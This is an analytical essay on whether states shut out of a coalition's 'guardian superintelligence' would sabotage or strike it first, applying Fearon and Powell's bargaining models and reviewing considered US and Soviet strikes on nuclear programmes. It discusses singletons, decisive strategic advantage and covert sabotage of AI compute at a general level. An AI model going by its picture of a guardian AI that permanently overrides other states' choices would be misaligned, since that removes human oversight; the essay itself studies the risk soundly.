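# Would States Shut Out of a Decisive AI Project Attack It First?

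## Guardian superintelligence and the states left outside it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, within a decade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that superintelligence may soon follow through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of improvement speeds up the next.

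Some people who fear a badly built superintelligence have proposed building a good one as a guardian. It would have a limited protective mandate, chiefly to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Probably only a rich state or a coalition of states could afford one. An excluded state is one outside the project that expects it to be decisive but has no share in its control. Analysts of international relations since Thucydides have treated shifts in power as a cause of war, and a working guardian would shift power enormously. An excluded state might therefore sabotage or bomb the project before it was finished.

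### Where the guardian idea comes from

An early version of this idea is the "Sysop" in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a single friendly superintelligence that would serve as the operating system for the whole solar system. Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of AI risk, argued for it partly on statistical grounds. If every new superintelligence founded its own community, most might be harmless, but eventually one would attack and absorb everyone who lacked a superintelligent defender. Perfect defences would not solve the problem, because a cruel regime could torture its own subjects behind them and nobody could intervene. Under a Sysop, people could live more or less as they liked unless they tried to conquer others or torture their subjects. Yudkowsky did not think programmers should decide in advance whether there should be a Sysop, and in a mailing-list post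 he called it a prediction about what the first friendly superintelligence would choose.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a more modest guardian that would be easier to build. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a very large force of robots. Its fixed goals would include reducing disease and scarcity, preventing the development of technologies that threatened its other goals, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Humanity could use that time to work out how to build the successor safely.

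Both machines are examples of a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single top-level decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world government would count, and so would an almost invisible superintelligence that enforced a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom argues that singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He also warns that if one goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, and no healthier civilization is left to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

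### Why a protective mandate may not reassure outsiders

The protective clause itself is a problem for excluded states, because if the guardian stops everyone else from building superintelligence, whoever controls it on its first day keeps that position for as long as it runs. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable forever. Goertzel's wording covers more than AI, since a rival's missiles or chip factories could plausibly count as technologies that threaten the Nanny's other goals. He did propose giving the Nanny a strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose. But no single country contains a majority of humanity, so this safeguard gives an excluded state no veto.

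A guardian's equipment is a separate worry for excluded states. To find a hidden AI project, a guardian needs surveillance that reaches into every country, and it needs a way to act on what it finds. Similar abilities might help to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts already fear advanced AI could do so. An excluded state with nuclear weapons would have to consider whether its deterrent could survive, even if the guardian had promised to leave the state alone.

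If the controllers can amend the mandate, they could widen it from blocking dangerous AI to blocking dangerous biology, for example, and then to blocking a rival's rearmament. Their promise not to do this would be worth little once nobody could punish them for breaking it, which is a form of the commitment problem (a bargain fails because one side cannot bind its stronger future self). If the controllers cannot amend the mandate, its mistakes become permanent. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect answer to this problem, and proposed only that the Nanny should stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals. His 200-year limit was not essential to the idea, since his 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also allows for a Nanny that holds off dramatically superhuman AI forever.

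Jim Fehlinger raised a similar objection with Yudkowsky on a mailing list in March 2001, pointing out that forever is a long time and that a Sysop might change in some unforeseen way. Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop would be a friendly superintelligence that had itself judged the arrangement best, and that only a wildly implausible catastrophe could break it. A rival government has no way to check the machine's goodwill, though the reply may satisfy someone who already trusts it. If the builders really have left the decision to the machine, that government also has nobody to bargain with.

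How the guardian is created also matters. Goertzel thought that either one party would install it without asking everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more than they do today. Even a formally multilateral guardian might not satisfy states that expect to be outvoted. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading guide to Bostrom's later work, one participant recalled the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under a body connected to the United Nations. The participant said the Soviet Union refused because the communist states were outnumbered in the UN.

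Not every excluded state would necessarily be hostile. A government that feared runaway AI more than it feared the coalition might prefer someone else's guardian to none, and Goertzel's version would also be obliged to provide it with cures and material abundance. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created early enough could prevent a single state from gaining a decisive technology and using it to harm everyone else. Excluded states would have to weigh these benefits against a probably permanent loss of independence.

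### Decisive strategic advantage

The underlying fear is that one project will gain what Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The book also explains how a modest head start could grow into one. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from roughly human-level AI to the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort does, and another three months to reach superintelligence. A rival on the same timeline but six months behind will still be three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. The leader could use those months to disable the competition.

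Several writers doubt that any project could get so far ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong argument against a start-up taking over the world, but it is much weaker against a coalition of rich states, because a coalition that already produced a third of the world's output would match everyone else by doubling its own.

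Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, raises a different doubt, which does apply to large states. A much more powerful state often cannot impose its will on an opponent without unacceptable losses, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The gap in power between the United States and China is far smaller than in those wars. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), likewise warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Its owner would have to find uses for it that were effective and worthwhile.

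These are good reasons to doubt that a guardian would deliver world domination on schedule. They are weaker reasons to expect that excluded states won't attack, because those states act on what they believe the project will do. If their leaders think the advantage will be decisive, they have the same motive to attack whether or not they are right. Mateusz makes a related point about the builders, who could race for a decisive advantage that turns out to be unattainable and leave both sides in a dangerous standoff that neither would have chosen.

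### Preventive attack, preemptive attack and lesser hostile acts

A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now because the attacker expects to be in a worse position later. That expectation is a forecast, which may concern events years away and may be wrong. A preemptive attack is force used because the attacker believes, from signs such as armies moving or missiles being fuelled, that the enemy is about to attack.

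Bostrom's book describes a race to build superintelligence that could lead to either a preventive or a preemptive strike. One of two nations pulls ahead. The laggard, expecting to lose everything, considers a desperate preventive strike while it still can. The leader sees this coming and considers a preemptive strike on the laggard. A project that threatens nobody directly can therefore still give both sides a reason to attack. Writers on AI often blur the two terms. Mateusz, for example, raises the possibility that China might launch a "pre-emptive" strike on an America close to a decisive AI. That strike would be preventive, since its purpose would be to stop the United States from acquiring the advantage.

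An excluded state has milder options than open attack. The mildest is espionage, which lets it learn how close the project is to succeeding and perhaps copy it. Copying does not slow the leader, but it may remove the reason to attack by narrowing the gap. Covert sabotage, by cyberattack or with help from insiders, is more aggressive. The attacker can hope that the victim will blame an accident, or at least lack the proof to justify retaliation. An open attack would involve kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks with missiles or aircraft, on the project's compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI). These strikes are hard to deny and could begin a war.

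Some analysts already advise states to prepare for parts of this range. CNAS recommends that the United States get ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first, and run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal would go further and make the threat of sabotage a standing deterrent.

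Bostrom expected governments to think along these lines well before the present race. In Grace's summary of his argument, large powers that anticipated an intelligence explosion might want to monitor the people involved or take control of their work. Bostrom himself wrote that a powerful state might try to obtain a foreign project by theft, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy a project it could not obtain, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. He also noted that even a surgical strike could set off a larger war, and that the host's precautions might make such a strike impossible.

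### The race in December 2026

American companies lead in AI, with China close behind. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest release third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put downloadable models about half a year behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

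In Bostrom's example, a rival three months behind would just be reaching the crossover when the leader finished. If an intelligence explosion happens at anything like that speed, a lag that means little in ordinary commerce could matter a great deal. The published figure may also understate the real gap. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A foreign government judging the American lead has to guess how powerful those models are.

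AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Rendall and colleagues say the use of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The loop still seems to depend on people for new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

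It is less clear that Beijing sees itself in a race to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not yet the goal it is in Silicon Valley, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear bent on racing. Leaders who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to attack a project to build it, so an excluded state's fear may start late and then grow quickly.

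Nearly all of this literature imagines one American or one Chinese project, with the other superpower left out. An exception is Mateusz's discussion of the "entente strategy" of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which a group of democracies uses powerful AI to gain a clear advantage over its rivals. But that is a plan for winning a competition, and few studies examine how outsiders would respond to a coalition's guardian with a protective mandate. Applying the work on preventive attack to such a guardian is therefore an inference, and a coalition could make an attack either less or more likely. It takes in some of the states that would otherwise be excluded and can threaten heavier retaliation on behalf of the rest. But it may also have more sites to protect and more members who might leak, and the few powers still outside it would have good reason to feel surrounded.

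## Why a state expecting to lose power may attack early

Two long-standing theories describe how wars start when one state gains on another. In power-transition theory, the rising state tends to attack, and in preventive-war theory, the declining state does. A state shut out of a decisive AI project could fit either description.

### The riser or the decliner

A power transition occurs when one state overtakes another in overall power. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued in 1958 that industrialization shifts power between states faster than the international order can adjust. The dominant state has arranged that order to suit itself, so it has less reason to start a war than a challenger, which may fight to change the rules once it has grown strong. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler traced major wars to the different growth rates of the dominant nation and its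 challenger.

Preventive-war theory starts with a state's fear of losing relative power. Jack Levy's *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions* (2011) defines preventive war narrowly as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that dominant states start major wars when they foresee their steep decline. Levy warns that the label can mislead, because fear of decline may be only one of several necessary causes, as in Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. His definition excludes covert sabotage, so much of this theory concerns larger events than a cyberattack on a data centre.

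A state can be gaining on one rival while expecting to fall behind another. Germany in 1914 had been gaining on Britain for decades, which makes it the challenger in most power-transition accounts. But as James Fearon recounts in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), its leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war partly because they feared the further growth of Russian military power.

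China could be in a similar position. It is the rising power in ordinary economic terms, but if its leaders came to believe that an American-led coalition would soon have a guardian superintelligence, they would expect a sudden fall in relative power whatever their growth rate. An excluded state is therefore best understood as a declining state, because its leaders would act on the power they expect it to have rather than on its record so far. Copeland's version fits only loosely, since his declining states are dominant military powers and most excluded states would be weaker than the coalition from the start.

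### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, describes a country called Strongland with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. They are arguing over territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. Strongland can therefore expect 70 from fighting and Weakville 10. Any settlement that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 would leave both better off than war. Fearon asked why rational governments ever fail to reach such a settlement.

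Part of his answer is that states have private information and reasons to hide or exaggerate it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plans, because doing so might have ruined them. A state with secret access to a rival's AI project would face a similar problem, since proving that it had access would probably end that access.

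The commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the rising state promises its rival a permanent, generous share of whatever they are disputing in return for not being attacked. Both would prefer this to war. But nobody can hold the rising state to its promise, and once it is stronger it will gain by asking for more. The declining state can foresee this, so the promise does not secure peace.

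A declining state may attack even if the rising state is not aggressive. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the country, which relied on oil. Likewise, an excluded state could believe a coalition's sincere promise never to attack anyone and still expect to do worse in every later trade dispute and border negotiation.

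The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in to larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would not need to fight now. But both sides know that once power has shifted, fighting will be a worse choice for it than conceding.

### The condition for war

Fearon modeled this argument with an endless series of periods. In a simple version, the states dispute a good worth 1 in each period. A payoff in the next period is worth d times the same payoff today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient states. Owning the good forever is then worth 1/(1−d). The declining state would win a war now with probability p. If it waits, its chance drops to p − D and stays there. The winner keeps the whole good forever, and war lowers the declining state's payoff by c.

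For the declining state, fighting now is worth

p/(1−d) − c

If it waits, the rising state can concede at most the whole good today, which is worth 1. From the next period onwards, the rising state will concede only just enough to prevent a war. The declining state will therefore get exactly what fighting would be worth to it by then, which is (p − D)/(1−d) − c. Discounting this by one period gives the most that peace can offer:

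1 + d[(p − D)/(1−d) − c]

War follows when fighting now is worth more than this. After some rearranging, the condition is

dD/(1−d) > 1 − p + (1−d)c

The left side is the total value, over all future periods, of the winning chances that the declining state loses by waiting. The right side is what it gains by waiting. It can receive the whole good today instead of the share p it would expect from a war, and it delays the cost of fighting by one period. This is Fearon's condition in different notation. The condition applies only if the declining state would still be willing to fight after the shift, because otherwise the rising state would not need to concede anything later.

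The table uses d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, so owning the good forever is worth 10.

| Fall in winning chance (D) | Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.45 | War |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 50 | −45 | 1 | Submission |

With D = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the condition is 3.6 > 0.55, so the declining state attacks. With D = 0.05, the left side is only 0.45, so it accepts a deal. It attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than about 6 percentage points. That is a small decline to fight over, but the losses from war in this example are also small, at a twentieth of what the good is worth.

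The cost of 50 represents nuclear retaliation and is five times the value of owning the good forever. The declining state can expect to win only 5 by fighting, so war is worth −45 to it, and it would do better to submit even if it got nothing. The rising state knows this and may offer it nothing. Even uncertain retaliation can have this effect. If war has a one-in-ten chance of costing 50 and otherwise costs 0.5, its average cost is 5.45, which is still more than the declining state can expect to win.

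A decisive strategic advantage would go beyond the first row of the table, because it would reduce the excluded state's later chance of winning to roughly zero. The state would then not fight after the shift, so the most it could get from peace would be a full concession today, worth 1. War now would be worth 5 − c, so it would attack at any cost below 4. An excluded state might therefore accept a war that cost it almost 40% of everything at stake, though not one that cost several times as much. A much weaker state would have less reason to fight. If its initial chance of winning were only 10%, even a war costing 0.5 would be worth less than a full concession today.

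Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, whoever wins the war keeps the good forever, but an attack on a project's data centres might only delay the project, which would make attacking less attractive. The model also treats total submission as worth zero. Leaders who thought a rival's superintelligence would kill or enslave their people would rate submission far below zero, and might then prefer even a terrible war.

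### Powell's general version

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict. Each side can secure some minimum by fighting. Because fighting is wasteful, the two minimums add up to less than the total at stake, leaving a surplus that the sides can share if they stay at peace. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than this surplus in a single period. The rising state can keep the peace during a slow shift by making a series of modest concessions, but a fast shift would require larger concessions than it can make now or credibly promise for later.

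A one-off cost like c becomes trivial for very patient states, because they compare it with an endless future. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction k of the good. For very patient states, the condition for war is then D(1−k) > k. If war destroys a fifth of the good, a fall of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough. This is probably a better model of war between great powers, and it makes peace look much more likely when war would be very destructive.

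Preemptive attacks fit the same pattern, because when striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Negotiations can also shift power when the thing in dispute is a source of strength, as Czechoslovakia was at Munich in 1938. In the version of the model where war destroys part of the disputed good, small concessions need not lead to fighting, and only a fairly large shift in power ensures it. An excluded state that let a guardian's sensors onto its territory might be making a concession that shifts power, since the sensors could make later demands harder to refuse.

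Better information does not necessarily prevent this kind of war. Powell points out that British leaders were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. They became more willing to fight as they grew more confident that he would demand more than they would concede. An excluded state that was unsure of a guardian's purpose might put off a decision, then attack once it found out.

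### When nobody is sure that the shift is coming

In these models both sides know how far power will shift and when, but nobody knows this about superintelligence. The simplest way to include the doubt is to multiply D by the probability that the shift will happen at all, which here means the probability that the rival project succeeds. With D = 0.4 and small losses from war, the declining state then attacks if it thinks that probability is more than about 15%.

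That calculation has the government decide only once, but in reality it can usually wait and watch. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that may be developing nuclear weapons and another that sees its progress only imperfectly. If there is no deal, the observer waits until the weapons seem imminent and then attacks. It might have detected a late stage of progress, or it might have gone so long without good intelligence that it no longer dares to wait. In the second case, the programme may actually be far from finished. Much depends on luck, such as when the programme makes a breakthrough and when the observer learns of it.

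The historical record broadly supports the idea that observers wait. According to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the cases where intelligence estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments seriously considered an attack more than 14 times as often when the bomb seemed close. The attack rates are rough because they imply no more than about 13 attacks in total.

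Waiting would be harder with AI. A state alarmed by a rival's nuclear programme can have years left to act. In the example from Bostrom's book, the leading project takes only three months to go from the crossover to superintelligence. An excluded state that waited for clear evidence could easily miss its chance, so it would have to choose between attacking early, on suspicion, and not attacking at all.

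In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, which a state can choose not to make. Models of preventive war often take the shift as given, as if it came from economic growth that nobody had decided on. If a state's rival can see the investment perfectly, the state expects an attack and does not invest, and peace holds. But if the rival might not detect the investment, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. David Lake, replying on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, identified the paper's key innovation as the time lag between investing and gaining military strength, during which the rival can attack.

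In Debs and Monteiro's theory, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming at all. This counts against the hope that a precise, effective strike would be a safe option. Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme. Past strikes on nuclear programmes show a similar pattern. Many of the targets that Fuhrmann covers in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under international safeguards.

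A guardian project would be a deliberate investment, so under this theory the threat of attack could deter its builders, but only if the threat is believable and outsiders can see what they are doing. The threat isn't believable when the attacker's losses from war would be 50. Outsiders can count data centres, but most of the computing inside could be serving ordinary customers, and progress towards superintelligence would be much harder to observe.

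Bas and Coe found that better monitoring can encourage nuclear proliferation. A state with good intelligence can tell when a rival's programme is still far from success, so it may relax and give the programme time to advance. Similarly, a verification scheme for AI could reassure excluded states until shortly before a breakthrough. That would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but it might do little to stop the project.

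### How often shifts in power lead to war

The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not a war of conquest. If he was right, preventive motives are extremely important. But his claim doesn't show how often shifts in power lead to war, because it leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully.

Randall Schweller objected in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war. In his account, authoritarian leaders of declining states preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. The invasion of Iraq is a counterexample if Debs and Monteiro are right that it was preventive. An excluded democracy might still be less likely to attack than an excluded dictatorship, but its rivals could not rely on its restraint.

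The formal models seem to predict too much war, and *Peaceful Uncertainty* offers a reason. Leaders do not know how power will shift, so they have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. When the model includes this uncertainty, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in the standard versions. This is reassuring about gradual shifts in power, but may be less so about an intelligence explosion, because past trends would give leaders little warning of one.

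*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) adds that economic growth very rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power. Most of the peaceful shifts in the historical record were therefore probably slow, and states can manage slow shifts with gradual concessions. A guardian would shift power quickly, so the general record is a poor guide to how outsiders would react. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they can change the balance between two states within a few years, but governments still attacked in only a small share of those cases.

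*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the study that applies this theory to AI most directly. It considers three scenarios for a race to AGI and also concludes that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One possible reason, based on the condition for war, is that a state with a monopoly is already strong, so it has a better chance of winning now and would probably lose less in a war. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the earlier example, the loss that justifies an attack falls from about 6 percentage points to less than 2. A coalition with a guardian would be in this position, and its mandate would already commit it to stopping everyone else.

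## Strikes on Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes that were considered and rejected

Three times in the early Cold War, a nuclear power considered using force to stop a rival great power from building up a nuclear arsenal, but held back each time. American officials debated war against the Soviet Union from 1945 until the early 1950s, and strikes on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In 1969, Soviet officials asked foreign contacts how they would react to an attack on China. No attacker could have defeated the Soviet Union or China without heavy losses, and the same would be true of a coalition of rich states building a guardian.

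### The United States and the Soviet Union

At the end of the Second World War, the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons that it could not expect to keep. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but that leaders often advocated it only in veiled terms because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. The written record may therefore understate support for it.

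Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later became the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, was more open. In the late 1940s he wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Stalin to give in, but accepted that the West had to be ready to carry out the threat. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. An ultimatum gives the rival a way to avoid war, but the American plan for international control let the United States keep its own bombs until the control system was working. The commitment problem would have remained, because Stalin would have had to give up his programme first and trust the United States to give up its bombs later.

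American intelligence on the Soviet programme was poor. In 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so a government planning to attack just before the expected date would have struck almost four years after the test.

In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, set up a committee to study how well an atomic air offensive would work. According to the historian David Holloway, the committee's report of May 1949 concluded that the Soviet Union would remain undefeated even if atomic bombs hit seventy of its cities. The Joint Chiefs wrote that assumption into their emergency war plan.

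After the Soviet test, the Truman administration reviewed its whole strategy in *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper that Paul Nitze of the State Department and a small team drafted in early 1950. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn. His team expected power to shift within a few years, and estimated that within four years a Soviet surprise attack could seriously damage vital American centres. According to the full text in Air & Space Forces Magazine, planners guessed that 40 to 60% of Soviet bombs would reach their targets, so a stockpile of 200 would put about 100 on the United States.

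NSC 68 also sets out the case for attacking first. Supporters of preventive war said the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in every way but open force, and some added that democracies might never mobilize properly except in a war. Nitze's team called this second argument powerful but rejected war anyway. They expected the Soviet government to survive an atomic attack and thought its armies could then overrun most of Eurasia, including the Western European countries that the United States most wanted to protect. They also thought that being responsible for a surprise attack would be morally corrosive for Americans, and that many people abroad would doubt the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards.

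They allowed one exception, for a Soviet attack that was already under way or imminent, which would make the American attack preemptive. They also thought the preventive argument might return if the United States withdrew into isolation and the Soviet Union came to dominate Eurasia, because many Americans might then favour a surprise attack as a desperate attempt to restore the balance. An excluded state facing a nearly finished guardian could find itself in a similar position.

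In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the United States had partly put off the question of war until it was stronger. In his account, fear of losing the American nuclear lead influenced policy at the highest levels. Leaders avoided a showdown in the winter of 1950–51 because they felt too weak for one, but they became more willing to risk escalation as the military build-up took effect. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment.

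NSC 68 partly supports Trachtenberg, since its military objection depended on the forces available in 1950. But Nitze's team wrote that the moral and political objections ruled out an attack. When Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly called for a war to secure peace in August 1950, the government disowned the speech. Eisenhower's administration formally rejected preventive war in the mid-1950s, when American forces were much stronger, so military weakness cannot be the only reason the United States held back.

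### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

China's programme looked like an easier target, because it had only a few important sites and no bombs yet. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about it. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. Other officials worried mainly that China's neighbours would accommodate it, or that India and Japan would build their own bombs.

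American analysts had satellite and spy-plane photographs but misread the programme. They assumed that China would use plutonium for its first bomb, as the other nuclear powers had, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was enriching uranium for the bomb at Lanzhou, in a plant that the Americans thought was far from complete. A raid limited to the supposed reactor would have missed the Lanzhou plant. In late August 1964, the CIA's analysts judged that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year, but China tested one on 16 October.

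Nitze, by then an assistant secretary of defence, asked the Joint Chiefs in February 1963 how the United States might force China to sign a nuclear test ban. Their options ranged from propaganda and blockade to a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon against a Chinese target. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called overt force unrealistic. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in on the test ban.

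The more detailed plans also had problems. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on the Chinese sites. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

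Kennedy hoped to act with the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China and withdrawn its nuclear assistance. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a test ban and told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, because those without such weapons shouted loudest. Burr and Richelson think he could not have discussed attacking another communist state without serious political damage at home and abroad.

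Meanwhile Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, concluded in an October 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. American forces could devastate China, which would have little ability to strike the United States. Johnson thought that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this asymmetry, as The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts. He expected Chinese leaders to use the bomb mainly to deter attack and gain prestige.

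In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the possible forms of attack. He wrote that destroying the known sites would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, but would delay China's programme by only about four or five years. The United States might not have found every important site. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson thought the most politically feasible option would be a covert operation that the United States could plausibly deny, but he preferred to hold even that in reserve in case China committed open aggression.

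President Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation and without allies. They left open an attack on the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting, and recommended another approach to Moscow. The president agreed the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it did not matter to either superpower.

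The documents show what the president decided more clearly than why. The title of The Diplomat's article probably overstates the influence of Robert Johnson's study by crediting it with preventing a nuclear war. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the study, and one White House official wrote that it left less incentive to attack, but Bundy complained that a paper summarizing its argument played down the danger too much. A short summary reached the president's desk, and nobody knows how much weight he gave it. Burr and Richelson also point to his election campaign as the peace candidate and his determination to avoid war with China. They think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the argument.

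Bundy later dismissed the episode as talk without serious planning, but the Joint Chiefs' plan for an air attack and the joint planning group with Taiwan suggest that it went further. Some officials remained interested in using force after the decision of September 1964. In November the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Joint Chiefs that the Chinese sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. The following spring Nitze, now navy secretary, and other navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. They expected that voyage within a few years, but China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

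### The Soviet soundings of 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that Mao Zedong meant to deter Soviet aggression and that China's small nuclear arsenal had little influence on his decision. But the attack on a much stronger neighbour left Soviet leaders unsure what China might do later.

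Soviet forces struck back on 15 March. Over the next few months the Soviet Union offered talks about the border while hinting in broadcasts and newspapers that it might use nuclear weapons. It also began asking foreigners, including the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy, about a possible strike on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August in Washington, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those sites.

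Soviet leaders' beliefs about the future nuclear balance are poorly documented. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and most Soviet military specialists thought these could not survive a first strike. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the Politburo was terrified by the thought of millions of Chinese soldiers crossing the border. The Soviet Union probably knew more about the Chinese sites than the Americans had in 1964, since it had helped China plan part of the programme. Even so, American analysts doubted that Soviet leaders could be confident of destroying every usable weapon.

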